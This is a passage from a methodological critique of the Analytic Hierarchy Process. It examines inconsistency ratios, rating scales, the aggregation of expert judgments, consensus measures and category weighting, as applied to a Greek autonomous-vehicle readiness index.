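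They suggest a faster version of the index, which for seven items checks only 7 of the 35 triads, chosen so that each judgment appears exactly once. But full consistency among seven items requires 15 independent conditions to hold, so a matrix can score a perfect 0 on the seven chosen triads and still contain conflicts in the other triads.

Obata and Shiraishi ask whether a given inconsistency value means the same thing for matrices of different sizes. They propose that a matrix should be about as inconsistent as the average of the smaller matrices formed by removing each item in turn. An index by Peláez and Lamata meets this condition exactly. For each triad, it adds the ratio of indirect to direct comparison to its reciprocal and subtracts 2, then averages the results over all triads. In 3,000 random matrices of each size from four to seven items, CR came close to meeting the condition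 for five items or more, but not for four. The inflated RI of 0.58 for three-item matrices may explain part of the discrepancy at four items.

When an expert skips some comparisons, the ordinary RI, which is calculated for complete matrices, is too high. An expert who makes only *n* − 1 linked comparisons among *n* items can't contradict themselves, even when answering at random. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) warns that using the ordinary RI lets more matrices pass than Saaty intended, and that the excess grows with each missing answer. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) adds that the pattern of missing comparisons also matters. With four items and four comparisons, for example, the answers may form a loop of four, or a loop of three with the fourth item linked to one of them, and random errors build up differently in the two cases.

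### The same answers on another scale

Ordinary users find the 10% rule hard to meet. In *Implementing the Analytic Hierarchy Process as a Standard Method* (2013), Goepel reports a median inconsistency ratio of 16% among 80 participants in projects at a multinational company. A fifth of them had a ratio of 36% or more. Applying the rule would have meant sending back most of the questionnaires.

For the largest project, in which 65 managers in 14 countries compared growth strategies, Goepel raised the limit to 30%. He argued that the exact weights mattered little because the company wanted only the top three strategies for each country, and the managers later confirmed the final priorities. This is a reasonable defence of that project, but it would not apply to an index that publishes percentages.

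Goepel also converted the same answers to the lower numbers of the balanced scale. The median CR fell to 6%, so more than half the participants now passed, and the 80th percentile fell to below 20%.

The worked example shows how this happens. The table reads the expert's three grades on both scales.

| | Scale from 1 to 9 | Balanced scale |
|---|---|---|
| A to B (moderate) | 3 | 1.5 |
| B to C (strong to very strong) | 6 | 3 |
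| A to C (very strong to extreme) | 8 | 5.67 |
| A to C, by way of B | 18 | 4.5 |
| Weights of A, B and C | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 | 0.55, 0.34, 0.11 |
| CR, with the RI for the 1 to 9 scale | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| CR, with the RI recalculated for the balanced scale | – | 1.1% |

The direct comparison of A with C looks far too low on the 1 to 9 scale but slightly too high on the balanced scale, so the conflict comes partly from the numbers the analyst assigns to the verbal judgments.

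Some of the improvement is only apparent, because the balanced scale's smaller numbers produce less inconsistency even when the answers are random. For three items, the exact RI is 0.269 on the balanced scale, about half the 0.524 on Saaty's, and the ratio is also close to a half for very large matrices. If Goepel used the RI for Saaty's scale, his median of 6% is equivalent to about 12%. That would still be better than 16%, which is modest evidence that the balanced scale fits what people mean by the words. But a 10% limit has no fixed meaning until a study states both its scale and its RI. Goepel wished for well-founded limits that do not depend on the scale.

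### Different weights, same ratio

Suppose a second expert reverses the order of A and B, judging B to be twice as important as A and nine times as important as C, and A to be twice as important as C. The first two judgments imply that A is 4.5 times as important as C, which is again 2.25 times the direct answer. This expert's CR is the same as the first expert's, but the weights for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 instead of 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06.

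For any matrix, an analyst can multiply the weights by any positive numbers, adjust the judgments to match, and leave λmax unchanged. This follows from a result by DeTurck that Saaty (2001) cites in *Decision-Making with the AHP*. An expert who overrates road quality by a factor of three in every comparison will therefore have the same inconsistency ratio as if they had judged it correctly. The ratio alone doesn't rule out any set of weights.

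Comparion's help pages acknowledge that some people are "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". They compare the ratio to body temperature, because a high reading indicates that something is wrong but a normal one doesn't prove good health. The analogy is fair for random answers across the full scale, but it works less well for careless experts who give only mild answers, since they can still get a low ratio. Someone who marks every pair as equal has a CR of 0%. With three items, someone who chooses at random among "equal" and the mildest preference in either direction has a 70% chance of passing the 10% rule.

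The ratio is more useful for detecting experts who make large random errors, if they make enough comparisons. The table shows how often experts of different reliability would pass under Williams and Crawford's model of independent lognormal errors. A typical error is one standard deviation, and the results for four and eight items are approximate.

| Typical error in one judgment | Pass with 3 items | Pass with 4 items | Pass with 8 items |
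|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 83% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Factor of 2 | 58% | 47% | About 20% |
| Factor of 3 | 39% | 17% | Under 1% |

The 10% rule separates good judges from bad ones quite well when they compare eight items, but hardly at all when they compare three. Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak report a similar criticism by Bose in *Improving AHP Consistency through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2025), that the usual limits produce false positives for small matrices and false negatives for large ones.

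For the Greek index, the low ratio is therefore good evidence against large random errors in the infrastructure session, which had eight criteria. It is weaker evidence against such errors in the session on the four categories, whose weights affect the "low" label most. If the published limit refers to the experts' combined answers, the evidence is weaker still, because averaging reduces the ratio. BPMSG's *AHP Group Consensus Indicator*, a page on Goepel's website, notes that the combined ratio of a large enough group will fall below 10% however inconsistent its members are.

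### When the weights contradict the expert's order

A low ratio also does not guarantee that the weights match the expert's judgments. Bana e Costa and Vansnick propose a condition of order preservation. If an expert judges the first item's lead over the second to be greater than the third's lead over the fourth, the ratio of the first weight to the second should be greater than the ratio of the third to the fourth whenever possible. The following example has four items and a CR of only 5%.

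| Comparison | Expert's judgment | Ratio of AHP weights | Ratio of alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to fourth | 9.5 | 13.0 | 12 |
| Second to fourth | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8 |
| Third to fourth | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| First to third | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Second to third | 3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| First to second | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The expert rated the third item 5 times the fourth, and the first item 4 times the third. The AHP weights, 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041, make the second of these ratios larger than the first. Bana e Costa and Vansnick's alternative weights, 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04, give ratios in the same order as all six judgments. Row geometric means also reverse the order of the two ratios, giving 3.4 and 3.9.

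A defender of AHP can answer that the weights are working as intended. Both indirect comparisons of the third item with the fourth give a ratio just above 2, which suggests that the direct answer of 5 was too high. Saaty argues that the order of the items must come from all the direct and indirect comparisons together, and that closeness to the individual numbers "says little about order". The alternative weights also fit the sizes of the judgments less well overall, with squared errors about a third larger on the logarithmic scale.

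Saaty's exercise on the wealth of seven countries can show who is right, because the true figures are known. Its CR was 8%, and Bana e Costa and Vansnick found five violations of their condition in it. In one, the United States was judged 4 times as wealthy as the Soviet Union, and Japan 3 times as wealthy as France. The weights reversed the order of these ratios, giving 1.9 and 2.4. The actual ratios were 1.8 and 1.5, so the original order was correct. In another, Japan was judged 7 times as wealthy as China, and the United States 6 times as wealthy as Britain. The weights again reversed the order, giving 5.9 and 8.2, but the actual ratios were 2.5 and 7.6, so this reversal corrected a mistake.

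Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that it is best to ask the expert about a reversal. Bana e Costa and Vansnick's argument is stronger when the purpose is to record the expert's own priorities rather than to estimate a fact, because no outside figure can then show that the expert's order was wrong.

Their other finding, that CR can be low even when no weights preserve the order of the judgments, is harder to answer. In an example with five items, the expert's answers require the ratio of the first weight to the third to exceed that of the second to the fourth, and the ratio of the third to the fourth to exceed that of the first to the second. Multiplying these two conditions would make the ratio of the first weight to the fourth larger than itself. Yet CR is 3%, lower than in the examples where suitable weights exist, so an analyst who relied on CR would revise the wrong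 matrices first.

### Evidence on accuracy

Only a few of the studies discussed here compare the ratio with a measure of accuracy. In Abastante and colleagues' experiment on areas, excluding the students who failed the 10% rule reduced the mean squared error of full AHP by only 5%, a very small change compared with a standard deviation of about 7. This may be because the students shared a bias, such as exaggerating differences, that did not make their answers conflict.

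Maceika and colleagues also cite 2023 simulations by Sato and Tan, which found no significant correlation between CR and two measures of quality: how well the rankings conformed (*p* = 0.638) and how well the weights matched people's perceptions (*p* = 0.494). The lack of a significant correlation does not prove that CR is unrelated to these measures.

There is a mathematical reason to expect only a weak link between the inconsistency ratio and the accuracy of an expert's weights. In Williams and Crawford's model, the inconsistency among an expert's answers is statistically independent of the error in the geometric-mean weights. This holds for GCI with matrices of any size, and for CR with three items. If one expert filled in the same matrix a hundred times, the versions with the lowest ratios would be no more accurate on average than the rest. The ratio indicates accuracy only because some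 experts are more reliable than others, so it is better used to question an expert's reliability than to choose between matrices from equally reliable experts.

### Revising the judgments

An analyst who finds a high inconsistency ratio can ask the expert to reconsider, exclude the expert or let software change the numbers. Saaty recommends asking the expert, and explains in the 2001 paper how to find the judgment to ask about. The analyst divides each judgment by the ratio of the corresponding weights and looks for the result furthest from 1.

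In his house-buying example, the family's comparisons of the eight criteria at first had a CR of 17%. The family had judged the neighbourhood 6 times as important as the condition of the house, and this comparison had the largest discrepancy, 5.3. The value most consistent with their other answers was 1/2.2. Changing the 6 to 1/2 lowered the CR to 8.3%.

This completely reverses the family's opinion on that pair. Recalculating the original matrix gives the neighbourhood a weight of 0.188, second only to financing, but after the change its weight is 0.103 and it ranks fourth. The revision corrected a mistake if the family had entered the answer the wrong way round, but if they meant it, the revision replaced their view with one inferred from the other 27 answers. Saaty says people should change a judgment only as far as they find justified and, if that isn't enough, should learn more before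 deciding.

Removing items can also help locate a mistake. In a five-item matrix from Obata and Shiraishi, the expert judges the third and fourth items equally important and the fifth 3 times as important as the fourth, but then judges the third 5 times as important as the fifth. The three triads that contain both the third and fifth items account for 92% of the inconsistency measured by Peláez and Lamata's index. Removing the third item lowers CR from about 17% to about 4%.

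It is not always clear which judgment is causing the inconsistency. In the worked example, all three judgments are equally far from the weights, and the weight of A would become 0.53, 0.69 or 0.72 depending on which one the expert changed. An analyst who asks about only one steers the result, so it is safer to show the expert all three and explain the conflict.

Excluding inconsistent experts, as Hržica and colleagues did in Slovenia, avoids attributing to them judgments they didn't make, but it changes the panel. A 10% limit would have excluded more than half of Goepel's participants. The remaining participants may be more careful, or may only have given ratios closer to 1. For example, if the first expert had stated the square roots of the same three ratios, CR would have fallen from 7.0% to 1.7%.

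Inconsistent judgments can be repaired automatically, without going back to the expert. Maceika and colleagues reviewed 24 recent articles on managing inconsistency and found that most rely on increasingly complex algorithms. Wang and colleagues search for the lowest possible inconsistency ratio and get it below 0.01%. Sun and colleagues try to limit how far the adjusted judgments move from the expert's originals. Maceika and colleagues object that these methods treat human judgment as noise and give the expert no reasons for the changes.

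An analyst can easily reduce the inconsistency ratio to zero by replacing the judgments in the worked matrix with the ratios of the final weights. This does not change the weights. A low ratio after automatic repair is therefore no evidence that the expert's judgments were consistent. To assess that, a reader needs the ratio from before the repair.

Maceika and colleagues want language models to help the expert instead of correcting the matrix. They believe that inconsistency often comes from misunderstanding the task, and that a model could explain a conflict in ordinary language, answer questions and give its reasons for any change it suggests. This seems better than having the model fill in the matrix until CR falls below 10%, as Kampourakis and colleagues did. The model could still steer the expert, since someone tired after 28 comparisons may accept its first fluent suggestion. A fair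 trial would have some experts revise with a model and others with a plain list of their conflicting answers, on a task with a known solution such as the areas of figures, and compare the two groups' errors as well as their inconsistency ratios.

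## Combining experts and measuring their consensus

The Greek study's five authors all compared the categories and the criteria, but the index needs a single set of weights. Combining their answers can hide disagreement, because opposite judgments cancel out. A consensus rate is meant to detect this disagreement, but it is much more sensitive to some kinds than to others.

### Averaging judgments or weights

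*Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) compares two ways to form group weights. The analyst can average the experts' judgments on each pair of items into a single group matrix and calculate weights from it, or calculate each expert's weights separately and then average them.

Forman and Peniwati think the analyst should pool the judgments of colleagues who set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, because such a group acts as a single new decision maker. When the members have different values and remain separate individuals, they think the analyst should average the members' weights instead.

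Experts' judgments must be combined with the geometric mean, because the ordinary average can contradict itself. Suppose one expert judges A to be 9 times as important as B, and another judges B to be 9 times as important as A. The ordinary average of 9 and 1/9 is 4.56, so A would be 4.56 times as important as B. But the same judgments of B relative to A are 1/9 and 9, which also average 4.56, so B would be 4.56 times as important as A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which makes A and B equally important.

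Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only way to combine experts' judgments that meets four conditions, which Saaty restates in the 1999 paper. Each expert's judgment must contribute separately to the result. If all the experts give the same judgment, the group's judgment must equal it. Multiplying every judgment by the same number must multiply the group's judgment by that number. These three conditions still allow a family of averages that includes the arithmetic mean. The fourth condition is that reversing every comparison must turn the group's judgment into its reciprocal, and this leaves only the geometric mean.

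The theorem establishes how to average judgments, but the result can still mislead. Two experts with exactly opposite judgments produce a group judgment of 1, as do two experts who both consider A and B equally important. BPMSG's *Group Consensus Cluster Analysis* warns that equal weights may therefore reflect a deadlock. The geometric mean also gives a lot of influence to experts who make extreme judgments. If two people judge B to be twice as important as A, and a third judges A to be 9 times as important as B, the group's judgment favours A by 1.3 to 1.

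Pooling judgments can overturn a unanimous preference. In an example by Forman and Peniwati, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people prefer option 2 by 2 to 1, while the third prefers option 1 by 99 to 1. The judgments on the second criterion follow the same pattern, but a different person is the outlier. On the third, everyone prefers option 2 by 9 to 1. When each person's scores are calculated separately, option 2 wins for all three, with scores of 0.74, 0.53 and 0.53. When their judgments are pooled, option 1 wins by 0.53 to 0.47.

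Averaging the individual results can't produce such a reversal. Forman and Peniwati reply that the reversal doesn't matter if the members have given up their own preferences. It would still be hard to explain to three people who all wanted option 2, but in this example it takes a ratio of 99, far outside the usual scale, to produce it.

For a single matrix, the two methods give the same weights if the analyst uses geometric means throughout, as Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*. The type of average can change which criterion ranks first. The expert in the worked example has weights of 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06 for A, B and C. If a colleague has the same weights in reverse order, the ordinary average gives 0.355, 0.29 and 0.355. The geometric mean, after rescaling, gives 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29, which makes B the most important criterion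 although neither expert put it first.

The order of the steps also matters in a hierarchy. Suppose two experts give two categories equal weight, and each category has two criteria. In the first category, one expert splits the weight 0.9 to 0.1 and the other 0.1 to 0.9. Both split the second category equally. Averaging the local weights within each category gives every criterion an aggregated weight of 0.25. Taking the geometric mean of the experts' aggregated weights and rescaling instead gives the criteria in the first category 0.19 each and those in the second 0.31 each. The first category loses weight only because the experts disagree about what matters within it. Goepel's spreadsheet handles one session at a time, so the Greek index avoids this problem.

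### What averaging does to the inconsistency ratio

If every member's matrix passes the 10% test, the geometric mean of the matrices does too. *An experiment on the consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in AHP* (Aull-Hyde, Erdoğan and Duke, 2006) used simulations to reach the stronger result mentioned earlier, that the geometric mean passes if the group is large enough, however inconsistent the individual matrices are.

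A group's combined matrix can be consistent even when each expert's matrix is not, because contradictions in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one expert judges A to be 3 times as important as B, and B 6 times as important as C, but A only twice as important as C. The first two judgments imply that A is 18 times as important as C, which is 9 times the direct judgment. A second expert judges A equal to B and B equal to C, but A 9 times as important as C, so the direct judgment is 9 times the implied one. Each matrix has an inconsistency ratio of about 54%. The geometric means of the two experts' judgments are 1.73 for A over B, 2.45 for B over C and 4.24 for A over C. Since 1.73 × 2.45 is 4.24, the group's inconsistency ratio is zero.

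The result depends on such errors being independent. If every expert submitted the same contradictory matrix, the average would be that matrix, however large the group. The scale can bias all the experts in the same direction, for example when several want to answer 18 but the maximum is 9.

Averaging makes the 10% limit much easier to pass by luck. By a rough calculation, the chance of passing with random answers on three items rises from 21% for one person to more than half for a group of five. With four items, as in the Greek session on categories, about 40% of random groups of five would pass. A fairer test would compare the group's matrix with averages of the same number of random matrices, since those also become more consistent as the group grows. The simplest remedy is to report each expert's consistency ratio as well as the group's.

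### Giving experts different weights

An analyst who trusts some experts more than others can use a weighted geometric mean, raising each judgment to the power of that expert's weight. Saaty argues that people who know more should have more influence on any rational consensus. If two experts give judgments of 9 and 1/9, increasing the first expert's weight from one half to two thirds raises the group's judgment from 1 to 2.1.

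Someone then has to weight the experts. Forman and Peniwati report that Saaty suggested doing this with a separate hierarchy of factors such as expertise, experience, past performance and persuasive ability. They point out that if the panel itself fills in this hierarchy, the analyst already needs weights for the experts in order to calculate their weights. Ramanathan and Ganesh solved this mathematically by assuming that people deserve the same influence when judging each other as when judging the original question. Forman and Peniwati reply that this assumption need not hold, and mention equal weights as one possibility.

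Kułakowski and colleagues use expert weights to resist manipulation. In their example, six experts compare four options and all prefer the first, which leads the second by 0.37 to 0.31. A dishonest organiser adds two experts who lobby for the second option and rate the first very low. The second option now leads by 0.33 to 0.27, although six of the eight experts still prefer the first.

They test two defences. One gives less weight to experts whose results are far from the group's, counting the closest expert five times as much as the furthest. The other gives less weight to experts whose answers are inconsistent. Both put the first option back in front, by 0.33 to 0.32 and 0.34 to 0.31 respectively.

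They also simulated 4,000 panels of 20 experts. A briber paid the winner's strongest supporters to rate the runner-up at 9 and the winner at 1/9 against every other option. One to three bribes were usually enough to change the winner. In panels with an average consistency index of 0.1 or less, the distance method restored the original winner in 89% of cases and the inconsistency method in 85%.

These success rates partly reflect the simulation's assumption that all honest experts start from the same underlying weights and differ only by random errors. Under that assumption, an expert far from the average is probably dishonest. On a real panel, the outlier may be the only manufacturer or the only person who knows about road safety. A careful lobbyist can also submit consistent answers. Kułakowski and colleagues accept this, but consider it unlikely when experts have to compare many options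 quickly and in random order.

*A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) cites a recommendation by Ossadnik and colleagues to average experts' weights, but warns that extreme opinions can distort the supposed consensus. It also cites Duleba and Szádoczki's finding that methods based on distances between experts do better in large groups. It seems safer to use these distances to find disagreement and then ask the experts about it than to use them to reduce someone's influence automatically.

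### How the consensus rate works

Goepel adapted the consensus rate from ecology, where researchers use entropy to measure how evenly a habitat's population is spread across species. For an expert with weights *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

The entropy of a set of weights, *H*, is zero if one criterion has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, if all *n* weights are equal. Raising e to the power *H* converts entropy into an effective number of criteria, *D*. In Goepel's example, two managers weighted six criteria. The effective number was 4.3 for the manager who strongly favoured a single criterion and 5.3 for the one who spread the weight more evenly.

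For a group, the calculation uses three entropies:

- Alpha entropy is the average of the experts' individual entropies.
- Gamma entropy is the entropy of the experts' average weights.
- Beta entropy is gamma minus alpha.

If all the experts have the same weights, averaging changes nothing and beta is zero. If they favour different criteria, the average is more even than their individual weights, so gamma exceeds alpha. The ratio *D*α/*D*γ, which equals e to the power of minus beta, is therefore 1 when the experts fully agree and falls as their weights diverge.

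The last step stretches this ratio to a scale from 0% to 100%:

consensus rate = (*D*α/*D*γ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* = *D*α,min/*D*γ,max

The smallest possible *D*α occurs when each expert judges one criterion to be 9 times as important as every other. With three criteria, each expert's weights are then 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11, and *D*α,min is 1.82. The largest possible *D*γ is *n*, here 3, which occurs when the average weights are equal. So *r* is 0.607.

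The table works through two pairs of experts. In each pair, the second expert has the first one's weights in reverse order.

| | Weights 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 and the reverse | Weights 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 and the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha entropy | 0.808 | 1.086 |
| Gamma entropy | 1.094 | 1.099 |
| Beta entropy | 0.286 | 0.013 |
| *D*α/*D*γ | 0.751 | 0.987 |
| Consensus rate | 37% | 97% |

The second pair disagrees completely about the order of the criteria, yet its consensus rate is 97%. This is defensible for an index, because swapping one expert's weights for the other's changes no weight by more than 0.13 and so can't change a country's total by more than that. But the rate doesn't support the claim that the panel considers A the most important criterion.

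The rate is also based on a different average from the one most studies publish. Gamma entropy uses the ordinary average of the experts' weights, whereas Goepel's tool calculates the group weights from geometric means of their judgments. For the first pair, the ordinary average ranks A and C above B, but the published weights would rank B first.

Goepel's original 2013 formula had a different maximum for *D*γ. It assumed that each expert singles out a different criterion, so two experts could never make three average weights equal. BPMSG's *AHP Consensus Indicator* calls this assumption unnecessary, because experts can also favour complementary sets of criteria, and sets the maximum to *n*. The correction makes a large difference in small groups. The first pair above would score only 12% under the original formula. In one of Goepel's projects, two people weighted five performance indicators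 and had a consensus of 69%, which rises to 82% under the corrected formula.

With the correction, the consensus rate can also be above 0% when two halves of a group hold exactly opposite judgments, although BPMSG states that it will be zero. For example, if one half judges A to be 9 times as important as every other criterion and the other half judges the same of B, the corrected rate is 28% with three criteria and 51% with eight. Rates from sessions with different numbers of criteria are therefore not strictly comparable.

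### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% limit is where the label "high" begins in BPMSG's *AHP Consensus Word Scale*. To develop the scale, Goepel examined 35 group projects with 140 hierarchy nodes, each a set of criteria that a group had weighted. The consensus rates followed a normal distribution with a mean of 64%, and 99.5% of them should lie between 28% and 99%. Goepel then divided the range from 50% to 100% into four equal parts, named low, moderate, high and very high, so "high" starts at the midpoint of that range.

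The scale shows how a group compares with other users of the software. Its derivation does not link 75% to better decisions or more accurate weights. The published range implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so roughly one node in five would exceed 75%. In the corporate projects that Goepel described in 2013, only one of nine consensus rates exceeded 75%, yet participants readily accepted the group results.

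Goepel's pages also give different boundaries between low and moderate consensus. The word scale has four equal parts, which puts the boundary at 62.5%, but Goepel's 2022 manual puts it at 67.5% while citing the same data. A group with the average rate of 64% therefore has "moderate" consensus on the word scale and "low" consensus in the manual. All the versions put a boundary at 75%.

A panel with serious disagreements can easily score high on consensus. Meixner, Hackl and Haas (2020), in *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities*, asked eight experts from food companies, agriculture, non-governmental organisations, government and science to weight criteria for the sustainability of palm oil. The weight on economic criteria ranged from 0.05 to 0.46 and the weight on ecological criteria from 0.22 to 0.69. Every expert had an inconsistency ratio below 10%. Meixner and colleagues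 describe the group as far from homogeneous, yet applying Goepel's corrected formula to their published weights gives a consensus rate of 82%, which counts as high.

Averaging the experts' judgments hides how much the choice of oil depends on who is asked. With pooled judgments, rapeseed oil scored 0.43, certified palm oil 0.36 and conventional palm oil 0.21. Meixner and colleagues instead carry the lowest, average and highest weights through the calculation, which gives scores from 0.13 to 0.97 for rapeseed oil and from 0.10 to 0.89 for certified palm oil. These ranges exaggerate the uncertainty because they combine extremes that no single expert holds, but they show that the panel did not settle which oil to choose. Meixner and colleagues accept that a group making an actual decision needs a single result.

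### Subgroups

The most useful feature of Goepel's measure may be that an analyst can apply it to parts of a panel. The analyst calculates the measure for every pair of experts, puts the results in a table and reorders the rows so that similar experts are next to each other.

Goepel did this for nine managers who had weighted six organisational strategies. The whole group had a rate of 70%, or about 67% by the corrected formula. Eight of the managers fell into three subgroups, two with three members and one with two, whose rates were 94%, 92% and 93%. Between subgroups, the rate for a pair was as low as 40%. The managers therefore had three distinct sets of priorities, and the group weights were a mixture of them.

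BPMSG's online tool now automates this analysis. In its example, 13 people have an overall consensus rate of 52.4%, but two subgroups of seven and five people have rates of about 80% each, and one person belongs to neither. An analyst who finds such a split can publish separate weights for each subgroup and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. If they don't, the group average may lead to a recommendation that neither subgroup supports.

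### What other measures detect

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, which Pevcin and colleagues used to compare rankings of organisations, can also measure whether experts agree on the order of criteria. The analyst ranks each expert's criteria, adds up the ranks for each criterion and calculates

*W* = 12*S*/(*k*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *k* is the number of experts, *n* the number of criteria and *S* the sum of the squared differences between the rank totals and their average. If two experts rank three criteria in opposite orders, each criterion has a rank total of 4, so *S* and *W* are zero.

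Dispersion tests are applied to the judgments before averaging. Saaty and Vargas (2005), in *Dispersion of group judgments*, argue that a group will be satisfied with a decision only if its judgments are homogeneous and its members' weights are compatible with the group's. They start with the spread of answers to a single comparison, which the geometric mean doesn't show. Judgments of 9 and 1/9 have a geometric mean of 1, as do two judgments of 1, but the first two each differ from that mean by a factor of 9.

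The table compares the measures. Its last column gives the typical factor by which an expert's ratio differs from the group's. The ratio is that of the first criterion to the third for the three pairs, and of ecological to economic criteria for the palm oil panel.

| Panel | Consensus rate | Kendall's *W* | Typical spread of one ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 and the reverse | 37% | 0 | 10.8 |
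| 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 and the reverse | 97% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.80, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 75% | 1 | 2.8 |
| Eight palm oil experts | 82% | 0.40 | 2.7 |

The third pair agrees perfectly on the order but would give very different indices, because one expert puts 80% of the weight on the first criterion and the other only 36%. *W* does not measure this difference. For the palm oil panel, *W* and the spread of the ratio both show a disagreement that the consensus rate makes look minor.

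Delphi studies often use a simpler rule, declaring consensus when a set share of the panel, commonly about 75%, gives the same answer or a rating within the same narrow band. This figure is a proportion of people, unlike Goepel's limit of 75%. Some studies also require that answers have stopped changing between rounds. Only three of the eight palm oil experts gave ecological criteria a higher weight than each of the other two categories, so the panel would fail a 75% rule on which category matters most. The rule doesn't measure how extreme the dissenters' answers are, and repeated feedback can make experts conform as well as persuade them.

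None of these measures has a threshold that suits every panel. In *A Consensus-Based Best–Worst Method for Linguistic Multi-Criteria Group Decision-Making*, Labella, García-Zamora and colleagues (2026) argue that the threshold should depend on the context, the number of people and how far apart they are at the start. A group of hundreds, for example, can't be expected to reach very close agreement after a few revisions. Their method calculates the smallest changes to the experts' answers that would bring the panel within a chosen threshold. They intend these changes mainly as suggestions for a moderator to discuss with the experts, who would otherwise not have agreed to the result.

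### The consensus in the Greek study

The last column of this table is a new calculation that converts each Greek consensus rate into the approximate factor by which an expert's weight typically differed from the group's.

| Session | Items | Consensus rate | Goepel's label | Typical difference in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four categories | 4 | 78.5% | High | Factor of 1.5 |
| Policy and legislation | 7 | 86.4% | High | Factor of 1.4 |
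| Technology and innovation | 6 | 92.9% | Very high | Factor of 1.3 |
| Infrastructure | 8 | 91.8% | Very high | Factor of 1.3 |
| Consumer acceptance | 6 | 86.6% | High | Factor of 1.4 |

The version of the formula in the authors' copy of the tool matters little, because switching versions would change each rate by less than two percentage points and leave all five above 75%.

The 92.9% measures agreement on how to divide the technology category's weight among its six criteria. Mylonas and colleagues present it as reassurance about the category with the greatest weight, but that weight, 0.408, comes from the session on categories, where the rate was 78.5%, the lowest of the five. The weights within the technology category also matter little for Greece's result. Greece scores either 0 or 0.25 on every technology criterion, so no set of local weights could change the index by much more than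 five percentage points.

Experts can be seriously split over the categories even with a consensus rate of 78.5%. The invented panel below would produce exactly the published category weights and consensus rate. The last column applies each set of weights to Greece's published category results.

| | Policy | Technology | Infrastructure | Consumer acceptance | Greece's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
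| Three experts | 0.127 | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.174 | 27% |
| Two experts | 0.462 | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.194 | 39% |
| Group weights | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.155 | 0.201 | 32% |

Two of these five experts put policy first, with more than twice the weight of technology. By their weights, Greece is closer to "moderate" readiness than to "low". A similar rate could come from a panel in which all five put technology first, two giving it about 72% of the weight and three only 28%. These cases have different implications for the claim that technology matters most, but readers can't distinguish them from the published rate alone.

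Even complete agreement would be limited evidence, because the five authors are colleagues who read the same literature and chose the criteria together. If they share a mistaken belief about what makes a country ready, it will raise the consensus rate, and averaging will not remove it. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, averaging five experts reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. This concern is even stronger when one language model plays several roles.

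The Greek panel is unusually united compared with Goepel's other users. Among those users, only about one node in a hundred would exceed 92.9% consensus, and about one in eight would exceed 78.5%. The panel's agreement could mean that the questions have fairly clear answers for people who know the field, or that colleagues who work together think alike. In either case, it shows that the weights are not one author's personal view.

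The authors also have a professional connection to one of the criteria. The number of non-governmental organisations active in autonomous vehicles has the third-highest aggregated weight, and the authors' institute is one of the three organisations they count for Greece. There is no sign that this influenced their judgments, but outside experts could help rule it out. *Ranking the criteria for autonomous vehicle adoption from different stakeholders' viewpoints* (2026) instead ranks criteria separately for users, legislators, operators and manufacturers. Agreement between groups with such different interests would be much stronger evidence than agreement within one research team.

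Mylonas and colleagues could resolve part of the uncertainty without a new survey by publishing each author's weights for the four categories, only 20 numbers in total. Readers could then see whether all five put technology first and whether any of them would have rated Greece "moderate".

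## Combining weights across categories of unequal size

Even if the Greek study's five authors all gave the categories identical weights, the aggregated weights would still depend on how many criteria each category holds. Mylonas and colleagues consider this acceptable because the categories are close in size. Similar sizes keep any error small, but whether there is an error depends on what the experts had in mind when they compared categories.

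### How a larger category dilutes its criteria

Local weights sum to 1 in every category, so the average local weight is 1/6 in a category of six criteria and 1/8 in a category of eight. Multiplying by the category weight passes this difference on:

average aggregated weight = category weight ÷ number of criteria

Suppose four categories each have a weight of 0.25, and the experts consider the criteria within each category equally important. A criterion in a category of six then gets a weight of 0.042, and one in a category of eight gets 0.031. The first counts a third more than the second, although nobody has compared the two.

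In the Greek index, this dilution combines with the differences between the category weights.

| Category | Criteria | Category weight | Average aggregated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | 6 | 0.408 | 0.068 |
| Policy and legislation | 7 | 0.236 | 0.034 |
| Consumer acceptance | 6 | 0.201 | 0.034 |
| Infrastructure | 8 | 0.155 | 0.019 |

The experts gave policy 1.17 times the weight of consumer acceptance, but the average policy criterion has almost the same weight as the average consumer acceptance criterion. They gave technology 2.6 times the weight of infrastructure, and the average technology criterion has 3.5 times the weight of the average infrastructure criterion.

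R. W. Saaty calls it structural dependence when an item's priority depends on the number and priority of the other items. Scoring countries against fixed standards removes this dependence among the countries but not among the criteria. For example, a ninth infrastructure criterion would take weight from the other eight. The Finnish power-plant hierarchy avoids the problem because each of its three categories has three criteria.

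The effect is larger in the Slovenian framework for municipal AI readiness, whose categories hold four, five, two and two criteria. Voluntariness of use, the criterion with the greatest weight, is in a category of two. Multiplying each category weight by the number of criteria in that category and rescaling the results would have reduced the criterion's second-round weight from 20% to about 12%.

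### Barzilai's equivalent hierarchies

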